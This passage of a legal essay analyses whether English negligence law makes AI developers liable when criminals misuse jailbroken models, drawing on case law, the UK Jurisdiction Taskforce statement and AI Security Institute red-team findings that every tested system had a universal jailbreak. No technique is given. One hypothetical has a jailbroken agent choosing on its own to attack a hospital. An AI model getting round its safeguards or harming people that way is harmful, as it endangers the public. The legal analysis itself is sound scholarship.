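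In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords held that Borstal officers could owe a yacht's owners a duty of care. It assumed that the officers knew, or ought to have known, that the seven boys in their charge would probably try to escape by boat and cause damage. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before.

Lord Reid said that when a human act comes between carelessness and harm, the chain of causation survives only if the act was at least "something very likely to happen". A foreseeable possibility is not enough. He gave the example of a lottery ticket, whose buyer can foresee that they may win a large prize, though nobody would call winning it the natural and probable result of buying the ticket. If the act was likely, he did not think it mattered whether it was innocent or criminal, although he accepted that an adult's act would break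 the chain more easily than a child's.

Lord Reid also relied on *Scott's Trustees v Moss*, a Scottish case from 1889. A promoter had advertised that a balloonist would come down at a recreation ground. The balloon landed in a neighbouring farmer's field, and the crowd broke down the gates and fences to reach it and ruined the crops. The court allowed the claim against the promoter to proceed, although he had not wanted this to happen, because a crowd he had attracted could be expected to behave that way.

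Whether the misuse of a model is "very likely" depends on whether a court considers each user separately or all users together. Lord Reid remarked that some competitor must win the lottery, so the organiser can be certain that someone will win even though each ticket holder is wildly unlikely to. Similarly, any one of a developer's millions of users is very unlikely to commit a crime with a known jailbreak, but it is close to certain that somebody will. Counting across all users seems fairer, because the developer chooses its safeguards for all of them at once. Even so, the claimant would have to show that the kind of misuse that injured her was very likely, which is much easier for spam than for poisoning. The threshold is also unsettled, since Lord Reid went from "very likely" to "likely" within a few lines, and later judges have not agreed on how probable the act must be.

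The exception for control over a wrongdoer fits AI misuse badly in other ways. A developer can close a user's account, but it does not have the user in custody. The officers in *Dorset Yacht* also owed a duty only to people with property near the island that the boys were likely to take or damage while escaping, but the victims of a misused model could be anywhere.

A claimant might argue instead that the developer controls the model, even if it does not control the user. Tindall's widow made a similar argument about the accident scene, saying that control over any source of danger, whether a person or a thing, should be enough to create a duty. The Supreme Court found no clear authority for such a broad principle and did not need to decide whether to accept it, because the police had never taken control of the ice. The developer of a hosted model controls the thing that does the damage,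 so a claim against the developer could force a court to decide that question.

### Creating a source of danger

A person who carelessly creates a danger may be liable when someone else sets it off, if that interference was reasonably foreseeable. In the classic example, *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The driver's employer was still liable, because such mischief was one of the reasons not to leave horses unattended.

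The leading case on the exception is *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987). Littlewoods, a retailer, took possession of the Regal Cinema in Dunfermline on 31 May 1976, intending to demolish it and build a supermarket. Young people got into the empty building, and on 5 July somebody started a fire there. The fire seriously damaged a nearby café and billiard saloon, and damaged St Paul's Church so badly that it had to be demolished. The House of Lords held that Littlewoods was not liable.

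Lord Griffiths said that Littlewoods had stored nothing inherently dangerous in the cinema, which was no more tempting to vandals than any other empty building in a town centre. Nobody had warned the company about vandals, and only a 24-hour guard would have been likely to prevent the fire. He compared the claimants' argument to the fable of the prince who lost his kingdom for want of a horseshoe nail, because it added one foreseeable possibility to another and concluded that a fire was probable.

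Lord Brandon put more weight on what Littlewoods knew. Some local people had noticed what the youngsters were doing but told neither the company nor the police. He said that if Littlewoods had known, it should have foreseen the fire.

In the same case, Lord Goff gave an example in which a claimant might well win. A villager buys the fireworks for Guy Fawkes night and keeps them in an unlocked shed next to a neighbour's house, as everyone in the village knows. Some boys get in, play with the fireworks and burn the house down. The villager has stored something dangerous and tempting in a shed he knows is unlocked.

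A known jailbreak can resemble either the cinema or the shed, depending on what it unlocks. Instructions for a nerve agent are far more dangerous than fireworks, and the jailbreak may be public knowledge. Unlike Littlewoods, the developer also can't plead ignorance. But Lord Griffiths's fable would weaken the claim of the hospital patient who received the wrong drug after a ransomware attack. Each event between the jailbreak and the nurse's mistake is foreseeable given the one before, but a judge could still decline to find the injury probable.

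### Giving a gun to the wrong person

The exception for dangerous things is clearest when the defendant hands one to a particular person. In *Dixon v Bell*, the defendant sent a servant girl to fetch a loaded gun, and she was too young to understand what she was doing. *The Attorney General v Hartwell* (2004) extended the idea to an adult who understood what he was doing.

Laurent, a police officer in the British Virgin Islands, left his post, went to a crowded bar where his girlfriend worked as a waitress, and fired four shots in a jealous rage with his service revolver, hitting Craig Hartwell, a visitor. Laurent pleaded guilty to unlawful and malicious wounding, according to Casemine. Hartwell's claim against the police succeeded because of what they had done themselves. He could not recover simply because they employed Laurent, since the shooting had nothing to do with Laurent's police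 duties. The Law Gazette reported that two earlier incidents had suggested Laurent was unfit to have a gun, and that senior officers had responded to them with surprising casualness.

The Privy Council held that the police owed a duty to the public at large to take reasonable care that anyone they entrusted with a gun was suitable. The duty covered deliberate as well as accidental misuse. English judges do not have to follow Privy Council decisions on appeals from the British Virgin Islands, but they give them great weight.

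*Hartwell* helps claimants because it shows that someone who equips another adult can be liable for that adult's deliberate crime, and it recognises a duty to strangers whom nobody could have named in advance. Its facts are closest to those of a developer that gives an identified customer access to a dangerous capability despite warning signs. An example would be a developer that offers security researchers a version of its model with fewer safeguards, and admits a man whose earlier account it closed for writing malware. The comparison is much weaker for a model open to everyone, because the developer has not chosen the user or learned anything about him. It is also weaker because a revolver is made for shooting people, while most people use a general-purpose model for harmless tasks such as homework and email.

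### Promises to protect

A defendant may also owe a duty because it has assumed responsibility for the claimant's safety. In *Tindall*, the Supreme Court described this as an express or implied promise to take care to protect someone. Sometimes the claimant must also have relied on the promise. For example, an ambulance service owed a duty to a woman with asthma after its call handler assured callers that an ambulance was on its way. In *Michael*, the call handler had promised only to pass on the message, so the police had not assumed responsibility.

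This exception rarely helps the victims of misuse. Tindall's widow could not use it because the police had never communicated with her husband, and the victim of a criminal who used a model has usually had no contact with the developer. A developer's published promise that its model refuses to help with weapons might be some evidence of what the developer foresaw, but a stranger who never read the promise can hardly have relied on it. Users who have dealt directly with the developer have a better argument, and the developer's regular software updates may strengthen it.

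### A ship sold for scrap

The Court of Appeal took the source-of-danger exception to its limit in *Begum v Maran* (2021). Hamida Begum's husband died in a fall while breaking up an old tanker in Bangladesh, where the shipbreaking yards were notoriously dangerous. She sued a British company that had been involved in selling the ship for scrap. According to *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, the court found it at least arguable that the company owed a duty because it had created a source of danger, knowing where the ship was likely to end up.

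*Begum* is attractive to anyone suing over an open-weight model, because the company had parted with the ship before the accident and could no longer control what the yard did with it. But the court decided only that the claim was arguable enough to proceed, not that a duty existed. The yard also seems to have been careless with its workers' lives, not trying to hurt them. To use *Begum* in a misuse case, a claimant would have to establish the duty that the Court of Appeal left undecided and then extend it to deliberate crime. *Tindall*, decided three years later, does not discuss *Begum*.

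### The Taskforce and the knife maker

No English court has yet applied these exceptions to an AI developer. The most authoritative prediction comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English law applies to new technology and published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), an announcement from the barristers' chambers of one of the statement's drafters, notes that the Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce and that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it.

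The statement does not bind any court, but it may carry weight because English judges adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider reports in *AI liability clarified*. It covers only what LawtechUK, the Taskforce's parent programme, calls "non-deliberate AI harms". Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this means the liability of people who did not set out to cause harm. The statement therefore covers a careless developer even when the person misusing its model acted deliberately, but not a company that builds a tool for fraudsters.

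The Taskforce compares a developer whose model is misused to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some people will use its knives for violence, but it is not generally liable when they do. Freshfields, in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), explains the Taskforce's reasoning: the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. An AI developer is similarly unlikely to be liable for what a bad actor does with its model.

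The Taskforce allows two exceptions, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. One applies if the AI was "obviously dangerous", and the other if the developer should have used its power to prevent the misuse but didn't. Freshfields adds that the first exception concerns dangerous AI without suitable safeguards or controls. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce considers it "not impossible" for a developer to be liable for creating a source of danger in this way, but expects such cases to be rare.

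Both exceptions leave the difficult part open. A safeguard that is suitable at release may stop being suitable as new jailbreaks become known. The second exception depends on when a developer "should" prevent misuse, which is close to asking when it owes a duty. It is also in tension with *Tindall*, where the widow's lawyers conceded, rightly in the court's view, that an unused power of control does not create a duty. The two can be reconciled if the developer is already exercising control by running the model. On that reading, the second exception covers hosted models but barely applies to copies already downloaded.

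The Taskforce also thinks that circumstances must be more extreme before the developer of a more general-purpose AI becomes liable. One argument for this, which A&O Shearman reports in connection with developers' duties more broadly, is that a general model has too many possible uses for its developer to foresee each one. This is convincing for an obscure use that nobody thought to test, but not for familiar crimes such as fraud or malware attacks. A better argument is that a general model does a great deal of good, so a precaution that makes it worse for everyone sacrifices a lot. That affects how much care is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the developer owes none.

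The statement takes nearly the opposite view of harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously. According to Pinsent Masons, it treats a developer or deployer as "highly likely" to be liable for such harm unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Misuse and autonomous action will sometimes be hard to tell apart. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks an AI agent and tells it to make money by any means, and the agent decides by itself to attack a hospital. The criminal intended a crime, but the agent chose the method and the victim, so the patients would dispute the developer's claim that this was misuse and call it an autonomous act.

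### How good is the knife analogy?

The analogy between knives and models is sound in several respects. Both have many honest uses, and a criminal can misuse either one even if it has no defect. Making the manufacturer pay for every stabbing would also raise the price of knives for people who use them only for cooking.

A&O Shearman doubts the analogy because misuse of an AI model could have much more serious and widespread consequences. Someone with a knife usually has to attack people one at a time and in person, whereas someone with a capable model might attack thousands of computers at once or learn to make something that kills people they never meet. English law takes the size of a danger into account. In *Hartwell*, the police owed the public a duty because a gun is so dangerous to hand over, and nobody suggests a similar duty for truncheons.

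Scale justifies greater care, but does not by itself explain why the developer should be responsible for another person's decision. A court might also worry that greater harm means greater liability, perhaps more than any company could pay.

A difference between a knife and a hosted model that matters more for the legal rule is that the knife's manufacturer is absent when someone uses it, while the model's developer receives each request and runs the model that answers it on its own servers. The developer is more like a locksmith who goes out to open doors for customers, most of whom have locked themselves out. If a burglar gets him to open a stranger's house with a ruse that other locksmiths have warned him about, he can't claim that he merely failed to prevent the burglary, because he opened the door.

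The developer could fairly reply that a locksmith meets his customers, while no employee of the developer reads most requests. That may excuse the developer where the request looked innocent, but it is a weaker excuse when the developer has automated the whole service and knows its automatic checks fail against a particular trick. The rule about omissions also applies less strongly here, because the developer supplied the harmful answer.

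A manufacturer also can't make a kitchen knife that cuts onions but not people, so it can't reasonably be blamed for not doing so. AI developers do try to make models refuse harmful requests, with some success. The Taskforce recognises this when it asks about suitable safeguards, a question that would be odd for an ordinary kitchen knife. Even for knives, English law bars shops from selling most of them to children, and the developer of a hosted model is both manufacturer and shop.

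The analogy with a knife maker works better for open-weight models. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can't refuse the next request, just as a knife maker can't intervene when someone uses the knife. The remaining differences are that a model could cause harm on a larger scale and that its weights are easy to copy.

### Do publicised jailbreaks make a model a source of danger?

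Ming Song Oh takes a quite different view from the Taskforce's. In *Should Generative AI Have a Significant Effect on Questions of Liability*, a prize-winning student essay that Oxford's law faculty published online in 2025, Oh argues that existing exceptions can make AI companies liable for misuse. In Oh's example, a criminal jailbreaks a commercial model and uses its help to write ransomware. The victim loses money, can't find the criminal, and sues the company that runs the model.

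Oh begins with *Metropolitan International Schools Ltd v Designtechnica Corp*, which seems the closest existing case and favours the company. The High Court held that Google was not the publisher of defamatory text in its search results, because it merely helped people find what others had written. Although that was a defamation case, its reasoning suggests that a search engine owes no duty over what criminals do with its results. Oh replies that a search engine can only lead a criminal to material that someone has already published, while a model can build on existing material to produce something new, so the model's answer is the company's own product.

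The essay then applies the source-of-danger exception. Everyone in the industry knows that people can jailbreak models, so it is reasonably foreseeable that somebody will do so and cause harm. A company that knowingly releases a model with this flaw falls below the standard of reasonable care, since it could have improved the safeguards or limited the release to certain users. For the same reason, the criminal's act does not break the chain of causation. Oh argues that the more a company ignores safety problems, the harder it becomes to treat the criminal's act as a new cause.

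The distinction between search engines and models is persuasive, at least where the model contributes something that the criminal could not easily have found. Oh's inference from publicity about jailbreaks to liability is less persuasive. The publicity shows that misuse is foreseeable, but the House of Lords held in *Smith v Littlewoods* that foreseeability alone is not enough. If attackers can jailbreak every current model given enough effort, and everyone knows it, Oh's argument would also make every release careless, however good the safeguards, which no court is likely to accept.

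A narrower version of the argument would have a better chance. The claimant would identify a specific known jailbreak, show that it led the model to help with serious physical harm, and point to a reasonable step the developer could have taken in response. Such a claim is much closer to Lord Goff's unlocked shed and fits the Taskforce's exceptions, although the Taskforce would presumably expect few claimants to prove all of it.

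The usual objection to such a duty is that it would make the developer liable to an indeterminate class of people. A&O Shearman has doubts about the knife analogy but still expects successful claims to be very rare, because English courts are reluctant to accept such liability. It adds that established developers' extensive safeguards may show that they took reasonable care. Developers may also try to limit their liability by contract, but that would not normally affect a victim who never agreed to their terms.

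The objection is strongest where the loss is financial. One ransomware attack can cost the victim money, then its customers, then its customers' suppliers, with no obvious place to stop. Oh accepts this but would still let the direct victims recover. Oh proposes replacing the English rule against compensating pure economic loss with an approach from Singapore, where a court asks whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were sufficiently close, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The company would then pay the people whose files the criminal locked, but probably not a supplier who lost an order. That would be a large change in English law, and lower courts could not make it on their own.

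Physical injury is different, because courts already accept duties to very large groups of strangers. A driver owes a duty to everyone on the road, and in *Hartwell* the police owed one to the public at large. The number of possible victims did not matter there, because only the people the officer shot could sue for their wounds. A developer could object that a revolver holds only a few bullets, while one known jailbreak could contribute to injuries in many countries before anyone notices. But accepting that objection would excuse a company from taking care because its carelessness could hurt too many people, which would be a strange rule.

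## How would the test treat a known jailbreak of a hosted model?

Suppose a criminal injures someone with the help of a jailbroken hosted model, and a court accepts that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, perhaps because it had created a source of danger. The victim must still prove that the developer took too little care and that this led to the injury. Much depends on what the developer knew about the jailbreak, when it found out, and what it did next. The rules on carelessness are mostly well settled, unlike those on duty.

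### Four ways to know about a jailbreak

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew how dangerous phenol would be in a patient's spine, so he checked every ampoule for cracks. Neither he nor most competent anaesthetists at the time knew that a crack could be invisible. A textbook first drew British doctors' attention to the risk in 1951.

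In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal held that Dr Graham was not negligent and that the hospital was not liable. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that carried on in the same way after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a worker died of cancer after mineral oil had soaked his clothes every day for years. His employer knew of the risk but neither warned its workers nor arranged regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. He added that an employer that knows more than most may have to do more than most. A court would probably apply this reasoning to a developer, even though the developer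 does not employ the people its model helps to injure, because the reasoning concerns how knowledge affects the care required.

A developer can know about a jailbreak in four ways:

- it knows that jailbreaks exist in general,
- somebody has made this particular jailbreak public,
- somebody has reported it to the developer, or
- the developer's own logs show people using it.

Every developer knows that jailbreaks exist, so its position is much like that of Dr Graham, who knew that cracks were dangerous and took a precaution that suited what he knew. A developer with this general knowledge should likewise take general precautions, such as testing before release, several layers of safeguards, monitoring, and an easy way for outsiders to report problems. If it has taken them, it is not careless merely because somebody invents a jailbreak that nobody had thought of.

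A developer has to keep up with public jailbreaks of its own models, but a court would not expect it to find every one. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient suffered paralysis after a procedure that a report in *The Lancet* had linked to it. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because doctors can't read every article, though ignoring a series of warnings might well be negligent. A developer has less excuse than a doctor, since it can pay people to search for jailbreaks. It might reasonably miss a single post on an obscure forum, but it would struggle to justify missing a jailbreak that people had shared for weeks.

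A report to the developer is simpler to deal with because it has a date and a recipient. Its quality still matters, because staff can do little with a message that the model "can be tricked" but need almost nothing more once they can reproduce a dangerous answer. Leaving the report unread would not help the developer, given Lord Macmillan's view in *Donoghue* that a supplier who neglects his chances to learn of a danger is no better off than one who knows of it.

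Logs may be the most damaging evidence against a developer, because they can show that people are using the jailbreak and for what. They could supply the link between misuse and bodily injury that was missing in *Rankin's Garage*. But a developer can hold millions of conversations that no employee has read, and it would be odd to treat it as knowing everything in them. A court would more likely ask what reasonable monitoring would have found. If an automatic monitor flagged the conversations and nobody reviewed them, the developer would struggle to defend itself.

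### More knowledge and less time

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the approach in *Stokes* to several employers that knew different amounts about the same danger. Knitting workers had lost hearing through noise between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90, and the majority held that an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s, when a proposal for a lower limit became generally known. Two of the companies had understood the risk by the beginning of 1983, so the court held that their potential liability began years earlier than the others'.

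By three votes to two, the judges also restored the trial judge's allowance of two years for employers to introduce protective measures. The starting date was therefore 1 January 1990 for average employers and the beginning of 1985 for the two better-informed employers. The Court of Appeal would have allowed only six to nine months.

A developer could use *Baker* to argue that it needs time to respond to a report, and that following official guidance should count in its favour. Both arguments are sound, but the two years allowed in *Baker* would be far too long for a jailbreak of a hosted model. An employer had to measure the noise, choose ear protection and get its workers to wear it, whereas a developer can often block a particular jailbreak from its own servers. No English decision gives a figure, but a court would probably allow days or weeks for a serious jailbreak, and perhaps longer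 if only retraining would fix it.

### How well do safeguards hold up?

How much a court can reasonably expect of a developer also depends on what safeguards can achieve. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute said that its experts, posing as attackers, had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

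The effort needed to jailbreak a model varied widely. With one leading system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made it answer questions about biological misuse. With another, released six months later, the same task took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Protection also varied within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

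These tests covered systems released up to October 2025, so they are weak evidence of how long today's models would resist a jailbreak. They still help show how a court might compare developers. Since the Institute jailbroke every system it tested, a claimant can't prove carelessness just by showing that a jailbreak worked. But she can ask why one company's model could be jailbroken in minutes with a trick that was already public, when another's took an expert most of a working day.

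The developer might argue that its model is older or less advanced. But the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance). The strength of safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort and money the company had put into them. That helps the claimant, because the company chooses how much of each to put in.

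### Duties that continue after release

In *Donoghue*, the snail was allegedly in the bottle when it left the factory. A jailbreak may be discovered months after a careful release, so the claimant may have to rely on what the developer failed to do afterwards. English courts have accepted such claims against manufacturers for decades.

One of the best-known cases is *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), about a fault that could make the wheels come off Austin Allegro cars. *Cheap lives again*, a hostile socialist commentary from that year, says that two people suffered horrible injuries when their car lost a rear wheel, and that the company knew of the danger and tried to blame a distributor. The judge held that the company should have been open about the problem and recalled the cars. The company's internal documents were important evidence. Each side in English litigation must hand over relevant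 documents, even those that damage its own case, so a developer should expect its test results, messages and risk assessments to be used as evidence too.

*Hobbs v Baxenden* (1992) concerned insulating foam. According to the case summary *E Hobbs (Farms) Limited v The Baxenden Chemical Co Limited*, a spark from a grinding machine started a fire in a farmer's barn that spread to a neighbouring hangar and destroyed it. The farmer was negligent, but the foam's manufacturer was liable to him because it had made misleading statements about its product. The judge also said that a manufacturer that realises after a sale that past customers are in danger must take reasonable steps to warn them, even if it was not careless when it sold the goods.

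A duty to warn does little to protect people from misuse. The likely victims are strangers whom the developer can't identify, and they could do nothing with a warning that a criminal somewhere may be using a jailbreak. A detailed public warning would also help criminals find the weakness. The developer of a hosted model can protect people better by fixing the weakness or restricting the service.

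*Wright v Dunlop* supports a duty of that kind. Workers at a tyre company had contracted cancer from a chemical that ICI supplied to their employer. The Court of Appeal said that ICI owed them a duty to take all reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the chemical was safe, according to a passage reproduced on the Irish legal website legalguide.ie. A manufacturer that discovers a danger may have to stop supplying the product at once, though a proper warning will sometimes be enough.

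The developer of a hosted model is in ICI's position every day, because it supplies the product again with each answer. If it knows on Tuesday that a jailbreak produces instructions for a poison, and its model gives those instructions to somebody on Wednesday, the claimant can base her claim on what the developer did on Wednesday and hardly needs a special rule about duties after sale.

Hosting also removes some practical excuses, because the developer can fix the model itself without relying on anyone else to act. British Leyland could not mend a car until the owner brought it in. In *Coal Pension Properties v Nu-Way*, a gas booster exploded at a BHS shop in Oxford Street. CMS's *Heed this warning* notes that the manufacturer had investigated and recorded several earlier incidents with its boosters. The claim still failed because, as the Estates Gazette reports, the shop would probably have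 ignored any warning, and its incompetent maintenance had broken the chain of causation.

The duty may end if the claimant already knew about the danger. Osborne Clarke's *If it's broke, don't use it* describes a company that kept operating after two fires, although it knew a safety probe was defective, and then sued the probe's manufacturer over a third. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim, partly because the manufacturer's continuing duty might have ended once the company knew of the defect. A business that builds an app on a hosted model, learns of a jailbreak and keeps the app running could similarly lose a claim for its own losses, but a stranger poisoned by a criminal would not have known about the jailbreak.

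### Does issuing updates create a duty?

A developer might also owe a continuing duty because of its past updates. A&O Shearman reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that an application developer, or anyone else in the supply chain, may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has previously released updates to deal with risks of harm.

The Taskforce draws this from *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV* (2023). A company sued the developers of the software behind bitcoin it said it owned, saying that thieves had taken its access to a large amount of it. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the developers owed duties to bitcoin owners, because they had positive control over the software, updating the code when somebody found a bug.

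One objection is that this punishes care. If a developer takes on a duty by fixing problems but not by abandoning its users, a cautious lawyer might advise it to stop issuing fixes. A&O Shearman replies that stopping would probably be the greater risk, because a court might find a duty anyway and treat the missing update as a breach, and because without the update somebody is more likely to suffer harm and sue.

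The reply is convincing for a company that would probably owe a duty whatever it did, but less convincing for one whose only link to the claimant is its history of updates, since that company could reduce its legal risk by doing less. This problem is mostly theoretical for hosted models. Customers would leave a service that never fixed anything, and the developer has control because it runs the model, whether or not it makes updates.

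*Tulip Trading* is also weaker support than it first appears. It concerned fiduciary duties, which require loyalty to someone who has entrusted you with their affairs, and the court decided only that the claim was arguable. Bitcoin owners depend on the developers to protect their property, whereas the victim of a poisoning has entrusted the developer with nothing. A history of updates is more useful to her as evidence of breach, because it shows how quickly the developer can act.

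### How much care is enough?

A developer need not remove every risk it knows about. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road outside. Players had hit balls into that road only about six times in some 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent. Lord Porter said "it is not enough" for the event to be foreseeable; a reasonable person would also have to contemplate that injury was likely to follow.

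The Privy Council later held that people cannot always ignore a small risk. *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966) arose from the same fire in Sydney Harbour as the earlier *Wagon Mound* case, but the owners of two damaged ships brought this claim, and the evidence was different. It showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a real, though remote, risk that the oil would catch fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing and saved valuable oil. Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would disregard such a risk only for a good reason, such as considerable expense.

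The care a reasonable person takes depends on both how likely an accident is and how much damage it could do, as the High Court of Australia explained in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Pty Ltd*. A developer must therefore do more to close a jailbreak when the answers it unlocks are more dangerous.

American judges sometimes put these factors into a formula. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbour with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that its owner was careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, was less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

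*B* < *P* × *L*

English courts weigh the same factors without assigning them numbers. In *Stokes*, Mr Justice Swanwick's list included the likelihood of injury, its possible consequences, and the probable effectiveness, expense and inconvenience of a precaution. Judges also consider the social value of what the defendant was doing, and the Compensation Act 2006 allows them to ask whether requiring a precaution might prevent or discourage a desirable activity. A developer would rely on the Act if the only way to block a jailbreak was to stop the model from answering medical questions.

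English law also departs from the formula in a way that could hurt developers. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid thought that courts should ignore the difficulty of precautions where the risk was substantial. If a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating such a risk, it should not play there. Judges have not applied this consistently, but a claimant could quote it against a developer that knew its model was regularly helping people commit serious violence and argued that a fix would be too expensive.

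### A worked example

Suppose closing a reported jailbreak would cost the developer £2m. This covers the engineers' time and the value of the legitimate requests the model would then wrongly refuse. If the developer leaves it open, there is a 0.5% chance that somebody will use it to cause £1bn of harm, so the expected loss is 0.005 × £1bn, or £5m.

The developer has to compare the £2m cost of a fix with the part of the £5m loss that the fix would prevent. Closing one jailbreak rarely removes the whole risk, because some attackers will find another, so the developer isn't necessarily required to act just because £2m is less than £5m.

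| Effect of the £2m fix | Expected loss it prevents | Does the Hand formula require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | £2.5m | Yes, because it saves more than it costs |
| Removes a quarter of the risk | £1.25m | No, because it costs more than it saves |

The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. The fix that halves the risk is worth £2m only if the chance of disaster is at least 0.4%. If the chance were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the fix would prevent only £1.5m of expected loss. No expert witness could reliably tell these probabilities apart, so English judges have good reason not to act as if anyone could.

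The claimant also chooses which missing precaution to complain about. If the developer could have removed a fifth of the risk by spending £200,000 to block only the most dangerous requests, the formula would require it to do so, because this would have prevented £1m of expected loss. A claimant would be wise to look for a cheap, narrow measure like this before arguing that the developer should have fixed the jailbreak completely.

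How much risk a fix removes depends on how hard it is to find the next jailbreak. Closing the known one will stop many people if finding another takes an expert over seven hours, but may achieve very little if it takes 10 minutes. The developer with the worst safeguards would therefore have the strongest argument that any single fix was not worth making, which would be a perverse defence. The claimant can avoid it by arguing that the developer's safeguards were inadequate as a whole, and pointing to competitors that had done better.

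### What if everybody else does the same?

A developer will probably say that it responded as quickly as others in the industry. Judge Hand considered a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the court found that a tug without a working radio fell below reasonable care, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could save.

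English law is similar but perhaps kinder to defendants. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), another case about noise and deafness, Mr Justice Mustill said that industry practice influences the standard but does not settle it. An employer must keep up to date, but a court should be slow to blame it for "not ploughing a lone furrow". A developer would have a good defence if it answered serious reports as quickly as its most careful competitors, but not if it only matched the slowest.

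Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that an American court would expect a developer to know commonly used techniques but not to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. Choi also suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the accepted practices of the profession, because methods are changing fast and experts disagree. English courts treat doctors in roughly this way. A doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not usually negligent, provided the practice stands up to logical analysis.

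The comparison with doctors has some appeal for difficult choices about how to train a model, but it is less suitable for a decision to leave a reported jailbreak open. That decision is often about money and speed, which a judge can understand without belonging to the profession. The comparison could also let a few companies with similar commercial interests set the standard by which courts judge them.

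Judges might still be unfair to developers because they know what harm followed. Fathom, an American group that wants experts to set and update standards of care for AI, sympathises with jurors who must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests and safeguards ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy. This worry is serious when a court judges a whole training programme, but a reported jailbreak is much easier to judge fairly because the report, the staff's assessment and the date of the fix are all on record. Fathom itself notes that American claims over stolen data often accuse a company of ignoring known vulnerabilities.

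### From report to harm

The following invented case traces one jailbreak of a hosted model that the developer had tested well before release.

| Date | What happens | Effect on a later claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer releases the model, and nobody knows of the jailbreak | A claim over misuse would probably fail |
| 10 May | A user posts the jailbreak on a small forum | A claim becomes slightly stronger if ordinary searches would have found the post |
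| 14 May | A researcher reports it and shows that it produces usable instructions for a poison | The developer now has actual knowledge, and a claim becomes much stronger if it does nothing |
| 16 May | Staff confirm the report and find that a temporary filter would block the answers | Any further delay needs a good reason |
| 30 May | With no filter in place, a man obtains the instructions, and nobody reviews the alert | Liability is at its most likely |
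| 6 June | The developer closes the jailbreak | Claims over new misuse become weaker if the fix works |
| 20 June | The man poisons a colleague | She can now sue, but mainly over what the developer did before 30 May |

The date of the poisoning makes little difference to whether the developer was careless. The developer had fixed the jailbreak by 20 June, but the man already had the instructions. If he had obtained them on 12 May, his colleague's claim would probably fail, because the developer had no report and could reasonably have missed the forum post. If he had obtained them on 15 May, a day after the report, the developer could say it was still checking. By 30 May it had known for two weeks that a filter would work.

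The developer might explain those two weeks by saying that the filter also blocked questions from hospital pharmacists, or that engineers were making sure it did not break something else. *Roe* gives this some support, since the hospital had put the ampoules in phenol to prevent infections, and that precaution caused the disaster. A court would sympathize with a developer that was testing a risky change, but much less with one that postponed the work until after a product launch.

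The colleague might also argue that after 6 June the developer should have searched its logs for people who had used the jailbreak, and told the police. That claim is harder to make, because it comes closer to requiring the developer to rescue people from a danger that somebody else now controls, and it raises difficult questions about users' privacy. The alert of 30 May gives her a better argument, because a prompt review might have revealed an identifiable man asking how to poison someone.

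### Would the criminal have failed without the model?

Even a careless developer is not liable if the same harm would have happened anyway. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor carelessly failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic. His widow lost because he would have died even with proper treatment. A claimant usually has to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness.

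In a misuse case, factual causation depends on what the criminal would have done if the developer had acted properly. He might have found another jailbreak, used a different model, or learned the same thing from a book. Choi thinks that merely showing that an AI system was used will often be enough to prove factual causation, as when a driverless car hits a barrier, but recognises that the question becomes harder if the developer argues that more safeguards would not have helped.

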